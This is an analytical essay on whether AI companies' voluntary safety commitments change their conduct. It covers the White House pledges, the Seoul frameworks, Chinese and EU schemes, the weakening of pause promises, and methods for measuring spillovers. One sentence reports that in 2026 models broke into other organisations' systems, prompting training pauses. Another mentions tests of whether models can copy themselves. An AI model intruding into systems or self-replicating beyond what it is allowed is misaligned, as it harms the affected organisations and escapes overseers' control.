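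The promises researchers have scored most thoroughly are part of a national scheme. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

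Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

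The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but this can't be right. Only five companies scored anything, and none got more than two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 21.)

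A company can score low without having broken its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available. Scores can also overstate what a company did. Companies that make no images or audio automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which added 13 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple's entire score.

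Scores differed a lot between groups of companies.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Joined in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Joined in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Not members of the Forum | 10 | 41% |

Screening would produce this pattern, because developers that already tested their models had the least reason to hesitate when the White House asked for commitments. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. They suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

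The same pattern would appear if the commitments did constrain companies. The first seven companies to sign probably faced more scrutiny, and the Forum has published technical reports partly to help its members keep commitments like these. Forum membership may also be a result of the commitments, which ask companies to set up or join a body for sharing information. The Forum's four founders created it in the same month that they signed. If the commitments did lead companies to join, adjusting for membership could remove part of the commitments' effect.

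All six Forum members were also in the first group to sign, so the two patterns largely overlap. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum. It scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. This might suggest that signing early matters less than whatever Forum members have in common. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the low score may have little to do with either.

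The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior or attracted companies that were already careful, because it has no scores for companies that didn't sign and none from before July 2023. It may also attribute earlier work to the commitments, because one of the team's search queries covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed.

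Researchers could partly fix this. Wang and colleagues released the evidence behind all 480 scores, so researchers could date each item and count how many came before the company signed. They could then score a few companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, on the same indicators.

On the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such reporting is also advertising. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for every kind of risk that the commitments name. Companies mostly did what they had commercial reasons to do, as one would expect if the commitments had little effect. However, companies also have the most reason to keep the more burdensome practices secret.

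Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They can't have been doing this before they signed the commitments, because the institute didn't exist yet. But even without the commitments, the government might have asked for access and both companies might have agreed.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, outside auditors are to report to a committee of each company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord may therefore also be hard to score from public documents.

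### Twenty signatories and their frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to study because they include a promise with a visible result and a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. These risk thresholds were due before the next summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, and that summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

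Sixteen companies made the commitments in May 2024. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its list. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories that had published a framework and eight that had not. The table gives the date of each company's first framework, with an asterisk for those that joined after the Seoul summit.

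| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Google |
| Summer 2024 | Magic*, Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia* |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI*, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax*, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| None by June 2026 | Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

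An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes xAI's draft but lists Nvidia among the companies without a framework. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes twelve frameworks, so Nvidia probably published its framework within weeks of the summit. xAI replaced its draft in August 2025.

IBM and Samsung partly met the commitment. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the eight companies that had failed to honour the commitment.

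The Future of Life Institute found that, as of 3 June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in the Seoul commitments. Five months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Mistral's record supports that view, since a company could apparently ignore one promise for almost two years and still sign the next.

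### What the dates can support

Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI published its own five months before, so the commitments can't have caused either one. Google published its framework only four days before the summit, so it is unclear whether the commitments prompted it. Magic signed late and may also have had a framework before it did.

The leading developers' existing practices probably influenced the commitments more than the commitments influenced those developers. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it. Under the commitments, other companies then agreed to do what a few had already done. An agreement like this can attract leading members that already do what it requires while changing what the rest do, so a single average effect would describe neither group well.

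Companies that had not yet met the commitment provide better evidence of its effect. Of the original sixteen signatories, twelve had no framework at the start of 2025. Six of them published one in February, and the other six had not done so by the end of the year.

Six of the nine signatories that published their first framework after the Seoul summit did so in February 2025, which is too many to be a coincidence. If each had picked a month at random between June 2024 and December 2025, the chance of six or more picking that February would be less than one in half a million. Companies don't choose their dates at random or independently of each other, so this calculation shows only that something drew them to the same month. The reason was probably the deadline.

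Getting a company to publish a safety framework earlier is a smaller achievement than getting it to write one it otherwise wouldn't have. If the six companies would otherwise have waited until August 2025, when duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply to developers of the most powerful models, the Seoul deadline would have made each framework public six months earlier. It would not have changed the number of frameworks that existed by the end of 2025.

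The dates also limit how large the effect can be. Three of the signatories' twelve frameworks came before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can account for at most the other nine. Nine of twenty signatories is 45 per cent, so by December 2025 the commitments had raised the share of signatories with a framework by between 0 and 45 percentage points. These limits assume that Google didn't publish in anticipation of the commitments, and that the commitments didn't lead any company to abandon a framework it would otherwise have published. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no matching or regression.

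The eight missing frameworks show how weakly the commitments constrained companies. Publishing a document is much easier than delaying a model, and each company could decide for itself what to put in it. Almost half the signatories didn't do even this, so they probably felt little pressure to keep the harder promises, such as not developing a model whose risks they can't reduce. Some may have had a reasonable excuse, since a company that no longer builds frontier models has little need for a policy on their dangers.

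Ten companies signed both the Seoul and the White House commitments. The six with the highest White House scores all published a framework by February 2025. Of the other four, Cohere and Nvidia published one, and IBM and Inflection did not. The same companies tend to do well under both schemes, probably because of lasting characteristics such as size, money and a large safety staff. Researchers who study only one scheme could easily mistake the influence of these characteristics for an effect of signing.

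A company can publish a framework without changing what it does. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18 per cent, and several leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause. Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes largely from the companies themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reported that xAI had put most of its framework into practice, but that it was unclear how far Meta had implemented its own. By June 2026, the institute recorded Meta's as substantially implemented and xAI's as still in progress. Meta answered the institute's survey that year and xAI did not, so the change may be due more to who replied than to what either company did.

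### Other reasons to publish in February

The first rival explanation for the February group is that the companies expected regulation. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and officials were drafting a code of practice to go with it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, after its drafters had collected comments on the second draft. Companies therefore had good reason to expect the EU would soon want a similar document from them.

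But regulation alone would not explain why companies published in February. The AI Act's duties did not begin until August, so companies responding only to the law should have published closer to then. Mistral, which is based in France and highly exposed to EU law, published nothing. It seems more likely that regulation and the summit deadline worked together, because a company that would soon have to write a framework anyway lost little by finishing it in time for the summit.

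Some later revisions fit the legal timetable better than the Seoul one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that Meta revised its framework on 14 July 2025, xAI published its final version on 20 August, and Google DeepMind issued a third version on 22 September. No Seoul deadline was approaching, but the EU's duties took effect in August and California passed a law in September. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 as a sign that industry commitments had expanded. That count combines first frameworks written for the summit with revisions that may owe more to the law.

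Companies may also have published frameworks because their competitors had. Once three of the best-known developers had frameworks, employees and customers could ask the others why they had none. Imitation would normally spread publication over many months, because companies need time to notice and respond to their rivals. The few days between one February publication and the next were too short to write a serious framework, but a company could have finished one earlier and released it when a competitor published.

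Companies also like to have something to announce at a summit. Google released a new version of its framework in February 2025, although it already had one and the commitments didn't require another so soon. Anthropic's updates were less tied to the summit. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its policy, including one from October 2024 and one from March 2025, on either side of the summit. If companies chose February for the publicity, this may still be partly an effect of the commitments, which had made that summit the occasion for showing progress.

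Developers that never signed could help separate these explanations, but there are very few to compare. By June 2026, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, had not. This simple comparison favours signing, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese, and three Chinese companies that signed, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had not published a framework either. Among these five companies, signing made no visible difference.

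The closest Chinese equivalent came from a laboratory that had not signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer should add protections and oversight when its model approaches a "yellow line", and may have to restrict the model's development or release when it crosses a "red line". If the laboratory borrowed this idea from companies that had signed, its framework is a spillover of the commitments.

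### The Chinese industry pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments, organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess their models' safety before release, to keep testing them afterwards and to fix vulnerabilities quickly. The July 2025 update added a call for companies to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it.

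DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they had made similar pledges in China. If those pledges improved their testing, comparing them with Seoul signatories would make the Seoul commitments look less effective than they were.

The Chinese pledges may also have required little that was new. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before releasing public AI services that could influence opinion. A company that promised in 2024 to assess its models before release was therefore partly promising what the law already required. The official assessments deal mainly with content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", so any effect of the pledges should appear mostly in work the law didn't require, such as testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

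There is some sign that Chinese developers evaluate their models for risks, but hardly any of this work is public. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. A Concordia AI survey, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The other ten may have run no tests or kept their results private. The pledges could have affected DeepSeek in ways outsiders cannot measure, or they could have had no effect if DeepSeek had its own reasons for testing its models.

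### Signing for a legal advantage

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. The final version of the Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

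The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed.

The legal advantage of signing the Code changes which companies join, since a company may sign because it is careful or because signing is the easiest way to satisfy regulators. IBM and Mistral signed, although neither had published the framework it promised in Seoul. Signing the Code is therefore probably weaker evidence of a company's existing attitude to safety than signing a purely voluntary pledge. That would reduce selection bias but not remove it, because a company's size and legal resources probably affect both whether it signs and how it behaves.

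xAI's partial signature is informative because it shows which promises a company was willing to make. A single yes-or-no signature would have placed xAI with Meta among the refusers, or with Anthropic among the full members. Either would have been misleading in a study of safety, since xAI accepted the safety chapter and turned down the other two.

The number of signatories also overstates how many companies the safety chapter could constrain. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of developers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Aleph Alpha, a German signatory, could promise to follow it without changing what it does if none of its models qualified. Providers also gave feedback as the chapter went through several drafts, according to a statement published with the final Code and included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's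 *AI Act Documents*. Its requirements may therefore be close to what the largest companies were already prepared to do.

Because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they signed the Code, comparing signatories with refusers can't show whether the Act works. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful models, and it revised its framework the same month the Code came out. If Meta ends up behaving as safely as Google, which signed, the Code may have had no effect beyond the law. Or regulators may have held Meta to the Code's standard, in which case the Code changed Meta's conduct too.

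Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta, which refused the Code, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which accepted the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies can't establish much. The index's grades are also a flawed measure of what signing changes, because signing the Code is itself one of the 37 indicators, as is making the Seoul commitments. A company's grade can therefore rise when it signs, even if it changes nothing else.

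California's law has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how closely California's law and the EU Code match what companies had already written voluntarily. As a result, the best period for observing the Seoul commitments on their own lasted only from May 2024 to about August 2025. If Mistral publishes a framework in 2027, the date alone won't show whether it is keeping its Seoul promise long after the deadline, following the EU Code, obeying the AI Act or acting on what it signed in Paris.

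## Do commitments hold once they become costly?

Most of the promises AI companies have kept so far required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of whether agreements constrain anyone. A better test is whether members keep behaving well after their interests change. If an agreement only attracts those who already wanted to behave well, they should stop once they no longer want to. If it constrains them, some of the good behaviour should last, at least for a time.

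### New governments and old promises

A country that has accepted the IMF's Article VIII, which bars restrictions on payments, can't formally withdraw, but its voters can replace the government that accepted it. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) used changes of government to test whether the rule constrains countries. They were most interested in shifts from right to left, because left-wing governments are usually more willing to control the flow of money across borders. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories. To make the two groups as alike as possible, they used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that tries many ways of weighting countries' characteristics and keeps refining the best ones.

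In an invented example, 20 per cent of signatories and 45 per cent of matched non-signatories restrict payments when the government's politics have not changed. After a shift to the left, the figures are 35 and 50 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. If signing had only reflected the old government's preferences, the gap should have closed completely.

Grieco and colleagues found that signing Article VIII had a weaker effect after a government shifted to the left, but the effect was still significant. This supports the view that the rule both screened countries and constrained those that signed.

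The remaining gap between signatories and non-signatories measures how much the commitment constrains governments only if the new governments in both groups want the same things. A country with powerful exporters might both sign Article VIII and elect a more moderate left-wing government. Inertia could also explain part of the gap. Once a finance ministry has closed the office that rationed foreign currency, a new government may leave payments unrestricted because reopening the office is a nuisance, whether or not its predecessor signed.

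A broken promise also does not prove that an agreement only attracted members already inclined to comply. Simmons describes research by Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, who found that about 34 per cent of military alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a major change in a member's power, political institutions or other alliances. This pattern would appear if the treaties had no effect on members' behaviour, but also if they restrained members until compliance became too burdensome.

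Sometimes outside pressure makes a commitment harder to keep. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed other countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and in some cases threatened to withdraw military aid. Members of the court couldn't agree without going against their existing obligations. According to Simmons, Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law were especially likely to refuse. Of the four countries she studied closely, Australia, Costa Rica and Estonia refused, and Botswana gave in. The three that refused mainly cited consistency with their earlier legal obligations. This is some evidence that those obligations constrained them, although a government that simply liked the court might have given the same reason.

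### The promise to pause

Competition can change an AI developer's interests as sharply as an election can change a government's. A developer loses little by delaying a model when rivals are far behind, but a lot when they are close.

At Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic had already made a similar promise alone in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

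Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that promise with narrower ones. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
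2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when a delay would cost Anthropic the most.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Its policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had the consequence it feared. In return, it agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of its rivals, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

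Whether version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy breaks the Seoul promise depends on what counts as a threshold. Anthropic lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it can't commit to doing it all alone. If those recommendations are its thresholds, the policy allows what Anthropic promised not to do. If its threshold is whatever risk it considers worth the benefits, the policy is consistent with the promise, but the promise then rules out very little. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did at length.

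Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own promises depend on what its rivals did. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its post on the safety framework it revised in April 2025, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (the clause is quoted in full in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

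OpenAI's clause concerns how much its model would add to an existing risk, whereas the Seoul standard concerned the risk of the company's own model. If a rival's model without safeguards can already help amateurs make a weapon, a second such model may add little risk, so OpenAI could meet its conditions with a model that the Seoul promise would have stopped it from releasing.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject its internal safety advisers' recommendations, with a board committee overseeing such decisions, and conclude that the framework demands no safety measure at all. But we can't learn much about OpenAI in particular from a standard this strict. They stress that the framework is only a PDF file, and the same objection would apply to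 any voluntary policy, including the Seoul commitments.

A clause that permits weaker safeguards also doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any, because what a framework permits is a poor guide to what the company will do. In the summer of 2026, both companies paused some of their training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, even though they had already loosened their written promises.

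### Tracing 710 commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI could be exceptions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how safety frameworks have changed across the industry, using every public version Zhu could find from the twelve developers that have published a framework. Seven of these developers had published at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. For the main results, Zhu traced the changes in twelve of these pairs. For five of the seven pairs left out, Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

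Zhu traced each commitment from the older version of a pair to the newer one, then added commitments that appeared only in the newer version, for a total of 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered any of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, how much the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. For instance, replacing "will" with "may" is a material weakening. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

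Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu's counts imply that revisions did this to about 43 per cent of the older commitments, strengthened about 14 per cent, and left the rest materially the same.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these strengthened their frameworks, weakenings would be only 48 per cent of all material changes. The figure also weights all commitments equally, so Anthropic's promise to pause counts as much as a minor reporting rule. Zhu's result shows that companies usually loosened the promises they revised, but not that frameworks as a whole became weaker.

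The study then assessed whether a reader would learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Zhu's code | Change | Company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Its changelog states the change |
| Partially announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve | Its changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule but not in which direction |
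| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause | None of its twelve changelog items mentions it |

Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account. xAI published none for its four revisions. Companies failed to announce 64 per cent of 392 material changes if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 30 per cent if only fully unannounced changes count.

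The evidence that companies were quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings depends on where Zhu drew the line between a full and a partial announcement. By the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, which is no real difference.

That line is the least reliable part of the study. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and spot-checked the others. Three fresh runs of the model disagreed with some of the resulting codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 entries. The re-examination reduced the share of changes counted as silent from 53 to about 30 per cent under the lenient standard, but only from 67 to 64 per cent under the strict one.

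Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the study's codes on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

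Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and knew the hypothesis. Models from the same family may share the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the coding is right. The models also come from Anthropic, which is awkward because its frameworks account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings is still 67 per cent, so the general direction seems fairly secure. The figures for silence need human coders who don't know the hypothesis.

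One of Zhu's main examples shows how much judgement the coding takes. Zhu counts Anthropic's promise to pause as silently weakened in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" in the second version of its policy. But Anthropic wrote in the changelog for that revision that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and in a May 2025 version it still promised to pause training in some circumstances. Depending on which passages one relies on, Anthropic dropped its pledge in one step in 2026 or in two steps that began five months after Seoul.

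### Why the promises became weaker

Perhaps the promises never bound anyone, and Anthropic kept its own only while that was convenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from someone at the company, says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

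Anthropic's own account contradicts this in part. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to develop better filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet its standard. It activated the full set of safeguards for that standard in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. The company has an interest in saying so, and it might have built the filters anyway. Dated budgets and launch schedules could settle the matter if they showed that Anthropic moved staff or postponed a release to keep a model from violating the policy.

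A second possibility is that the promises delayed the weakening of safeguards. Anthropic's promise lasted almost two and a half years, and ending it required the board's approval and a long public explanation. To find out whether this delayed the change, researchers would need to know when the pressure to drop the promise began. They could also check whether developers that never made such a promise relaxed similar safeguards earlier. If Anthropic kept its safeguards a year longer than they did under similar pressure, the promise may have added about a year of caution.

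The revisions could also be reasonable learning. Anthropic has given two reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. In 2024, it lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. It also says it had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but found that its tests often couldn't settle the question.

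If learning were the main cause, revisions should follow new test results more closely than they follow competitors' releases. Some revisions should also strengthen old promises that proved too lax. About a quarter of the changes Zhu traced strengthened a commitment, which is a small share unless the first versions were deliberately overcautious. Researchers could ask independent experts to compare old and new passages without telling them which came first or which company wrote them. If the experts thought the newer passages protected the public at least as well, many of the changes Zhu counted as weakenings would be improvements.

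The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic's promise to pause constrained the company somewhat when the sacrifice was moderate but did not hold when the sacrifice was large. The company cites both what it has learned and competition as its reasons, but better tests alone would not require it to make a delay depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic also describes its old commitments as unilateral, although Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all made the same promise at Seoul. If Anthropic had expected those companies to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear pausing alone. The Seoul commitments apparently gave it little assurance about its rivals, which made its own promise hard to sustain.

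### The change of administration in 2025

In January 2025, the United States had the kind of change of government that Grieco and colleagues studied. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 were separate from the order, and nobody formally cancelled them. They were written to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

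If the companies kept these commitments mainly to please the White House, their conduct should have slipped after the administration changed and the White House lost interest. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on evidence published up to the end of 2024, three weeks before the change. Scoring them again on the same 30 indicators would show whether they continued to keep the commitments. The new scores should count only evidence about models released since then, because companies would otherwise earn points from old web pages for work they had stopped doing.

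Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI kept a less demanding commitment after the change of administration. They published their first safety frameworks within weeks of the inauguration, so they evidently did not need the US government to encourage them.

The more demanding promise, to pause, lasted another thirteen months. Anthropic gives three reasons for dropping it: an "anti-regulatory political climate", ambiguous test results, and requirements that no company could meet alone. The change of administration may therefore have had a delayed effect, by making it less likely that a law would hold Anthropic's rivals to the same standard.

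Judging from Zhu's data, politics in Washington is probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic's October 2024 revision, made under the previous administration, weakened 47 of the 57 existing commitments it materially changed. Naver, a South Korean company, weakened 11 of 15 in its revision, which is close to the industry average. That comparison is rough because Naver's earlier framework is public only as an English summary, but it is one of the few available from outside the United States.

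## What can be learned when few actors matter and they react to one another?

Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause partly because it expected its rivals to carry on. Almost every method described so far assumes that developers don't react to one another in this way. When researchers compare joiners with outsiders, they assume each developer's conduct depends on whether that developer joined, not on who else did. Statisticians call this the *no-interference assumption*, which Cox first set out formally in 1958, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026).

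A trial of blood-pressure pills can assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. AI developers compete for the same customers, hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so one developer's membership in an agreement can affect another's safety. If only its own membership matters, a developer has two possible safety scores, one inside the agreement and one outside. In an industry of twenty, it has a possible score for each of over a million membership lists (2²⁰) if everyone's membership matters.

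### How outsiders react

Outsiders may copy members. Google, for example, might adopt the Paris signatories' tests. They may also exploit a member's restraint, for instance by releasing a model while the member is still testing its own.

Work can also move to places that the agreement doesn't cover, as production may have done when countries with Kyoto targets imported more carbon-intensive goods. A developer could train a risky model through a subsidiary in a country that never joined. Under American chip controls, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could rent computing power in data centres abroad, although those controls aren't an international agreement. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict such rentals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

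Any effect of an agreement on actors who didn't join is a *spillover*. Researchers call it *leakage* when those actors do more of what the agreement discourages among its members.

Suppose half of all developers join an agreement, which raises their average safety score from 62 to 70. The other half copy some of the new practices, and their average rises from 40 to 45. Without the agreement, neither average would have changed. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 3 points (8 minus 5). But the effect on joiners is 8 points, and the average effect on all developers is 6.5.

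If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, then

difference-in-differences estimate = effect on joiners − effect on outsiders

*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives a fuller version, which also separates what a member gains by joining from what it gains because others joined.

Now suppose the outsiders cut corners to take advantage of the joiners' caution, and fall from 40 to 35. The estimate rises to 13 points, although the average effect on all developers is only 1.5.

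| How outsiders react | Change among joiners | Change among outsiders | Difference-in-differences estimate | Average effect on all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cut corners | +8 | −5 | 13 | 1.5 |
| They don't react | +8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| They copy | +8 | +5 | 3 | 6.5 |

The estimate is lowest for the agreement that does the most good and highest for the one that does the least. Leakage can make an agreement harmful overall. If the outsiders who cut corners build four fifths of the most dangerous models, the average weighted by each group's share of those models falls by 2.4 points (0.2 × 8 minus 0.8 × 5), but the estimate is still 13.

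Synthetic control can make this error larger. The method gives the most weight to the outsiders that most resemble the joiner, and these may be the competitors most likely to react. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the method may select the very comparison units that cause the bias. Suppose a joiner's closest rival makes up 80 per cent of its synthetic version, and two distant competitors make up the rest. If the rival copies the joiner and gains 5 points while the others don't react, the synthetic version rises by 4 points, and an 8-point effect is estimated as 4. A simple average of the three outsiders would have risen by less than 2 points.

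### Benefits that spread

Environmental economists have faced this problem with programmes in which a government offers companies good publicity and technical help for reaching environmental goals. Many studies found that such programmes did little to change participants' behaviour. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, advised against concluding too quickly from this that the programmes should be abolished, because a programme can spread cheap ways to reduce pollution to companies outside it as well as to participants. They argued that after the early phases of even a successful programme, it "may well be impossible" to detect a difference between the two groups.

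This argument was theoretical and doesn't show that any particular programme worked. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, provide some evidence for it. They studied the 33/50 Program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of toxic chemicals, and found that ignoring spillovers can lead researchers to significantly underestimate the programme's impact.

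Zhou and colleagues also distinguish the effect of taking part in a programme from the effect of the programme itself. In the example where outsiders copy, a joiner that had stayed out while the others joined might have copied them too, and gained 5 points. If so, its own signature added only 3 points, and the difference-in-differences estimate correctly measures the effect of signing but not the effect of the agreement. A company deciding whether to sign would want to know about the 3 points, while a government deciding whether to keep funding the agreement should care more about the 6.5.

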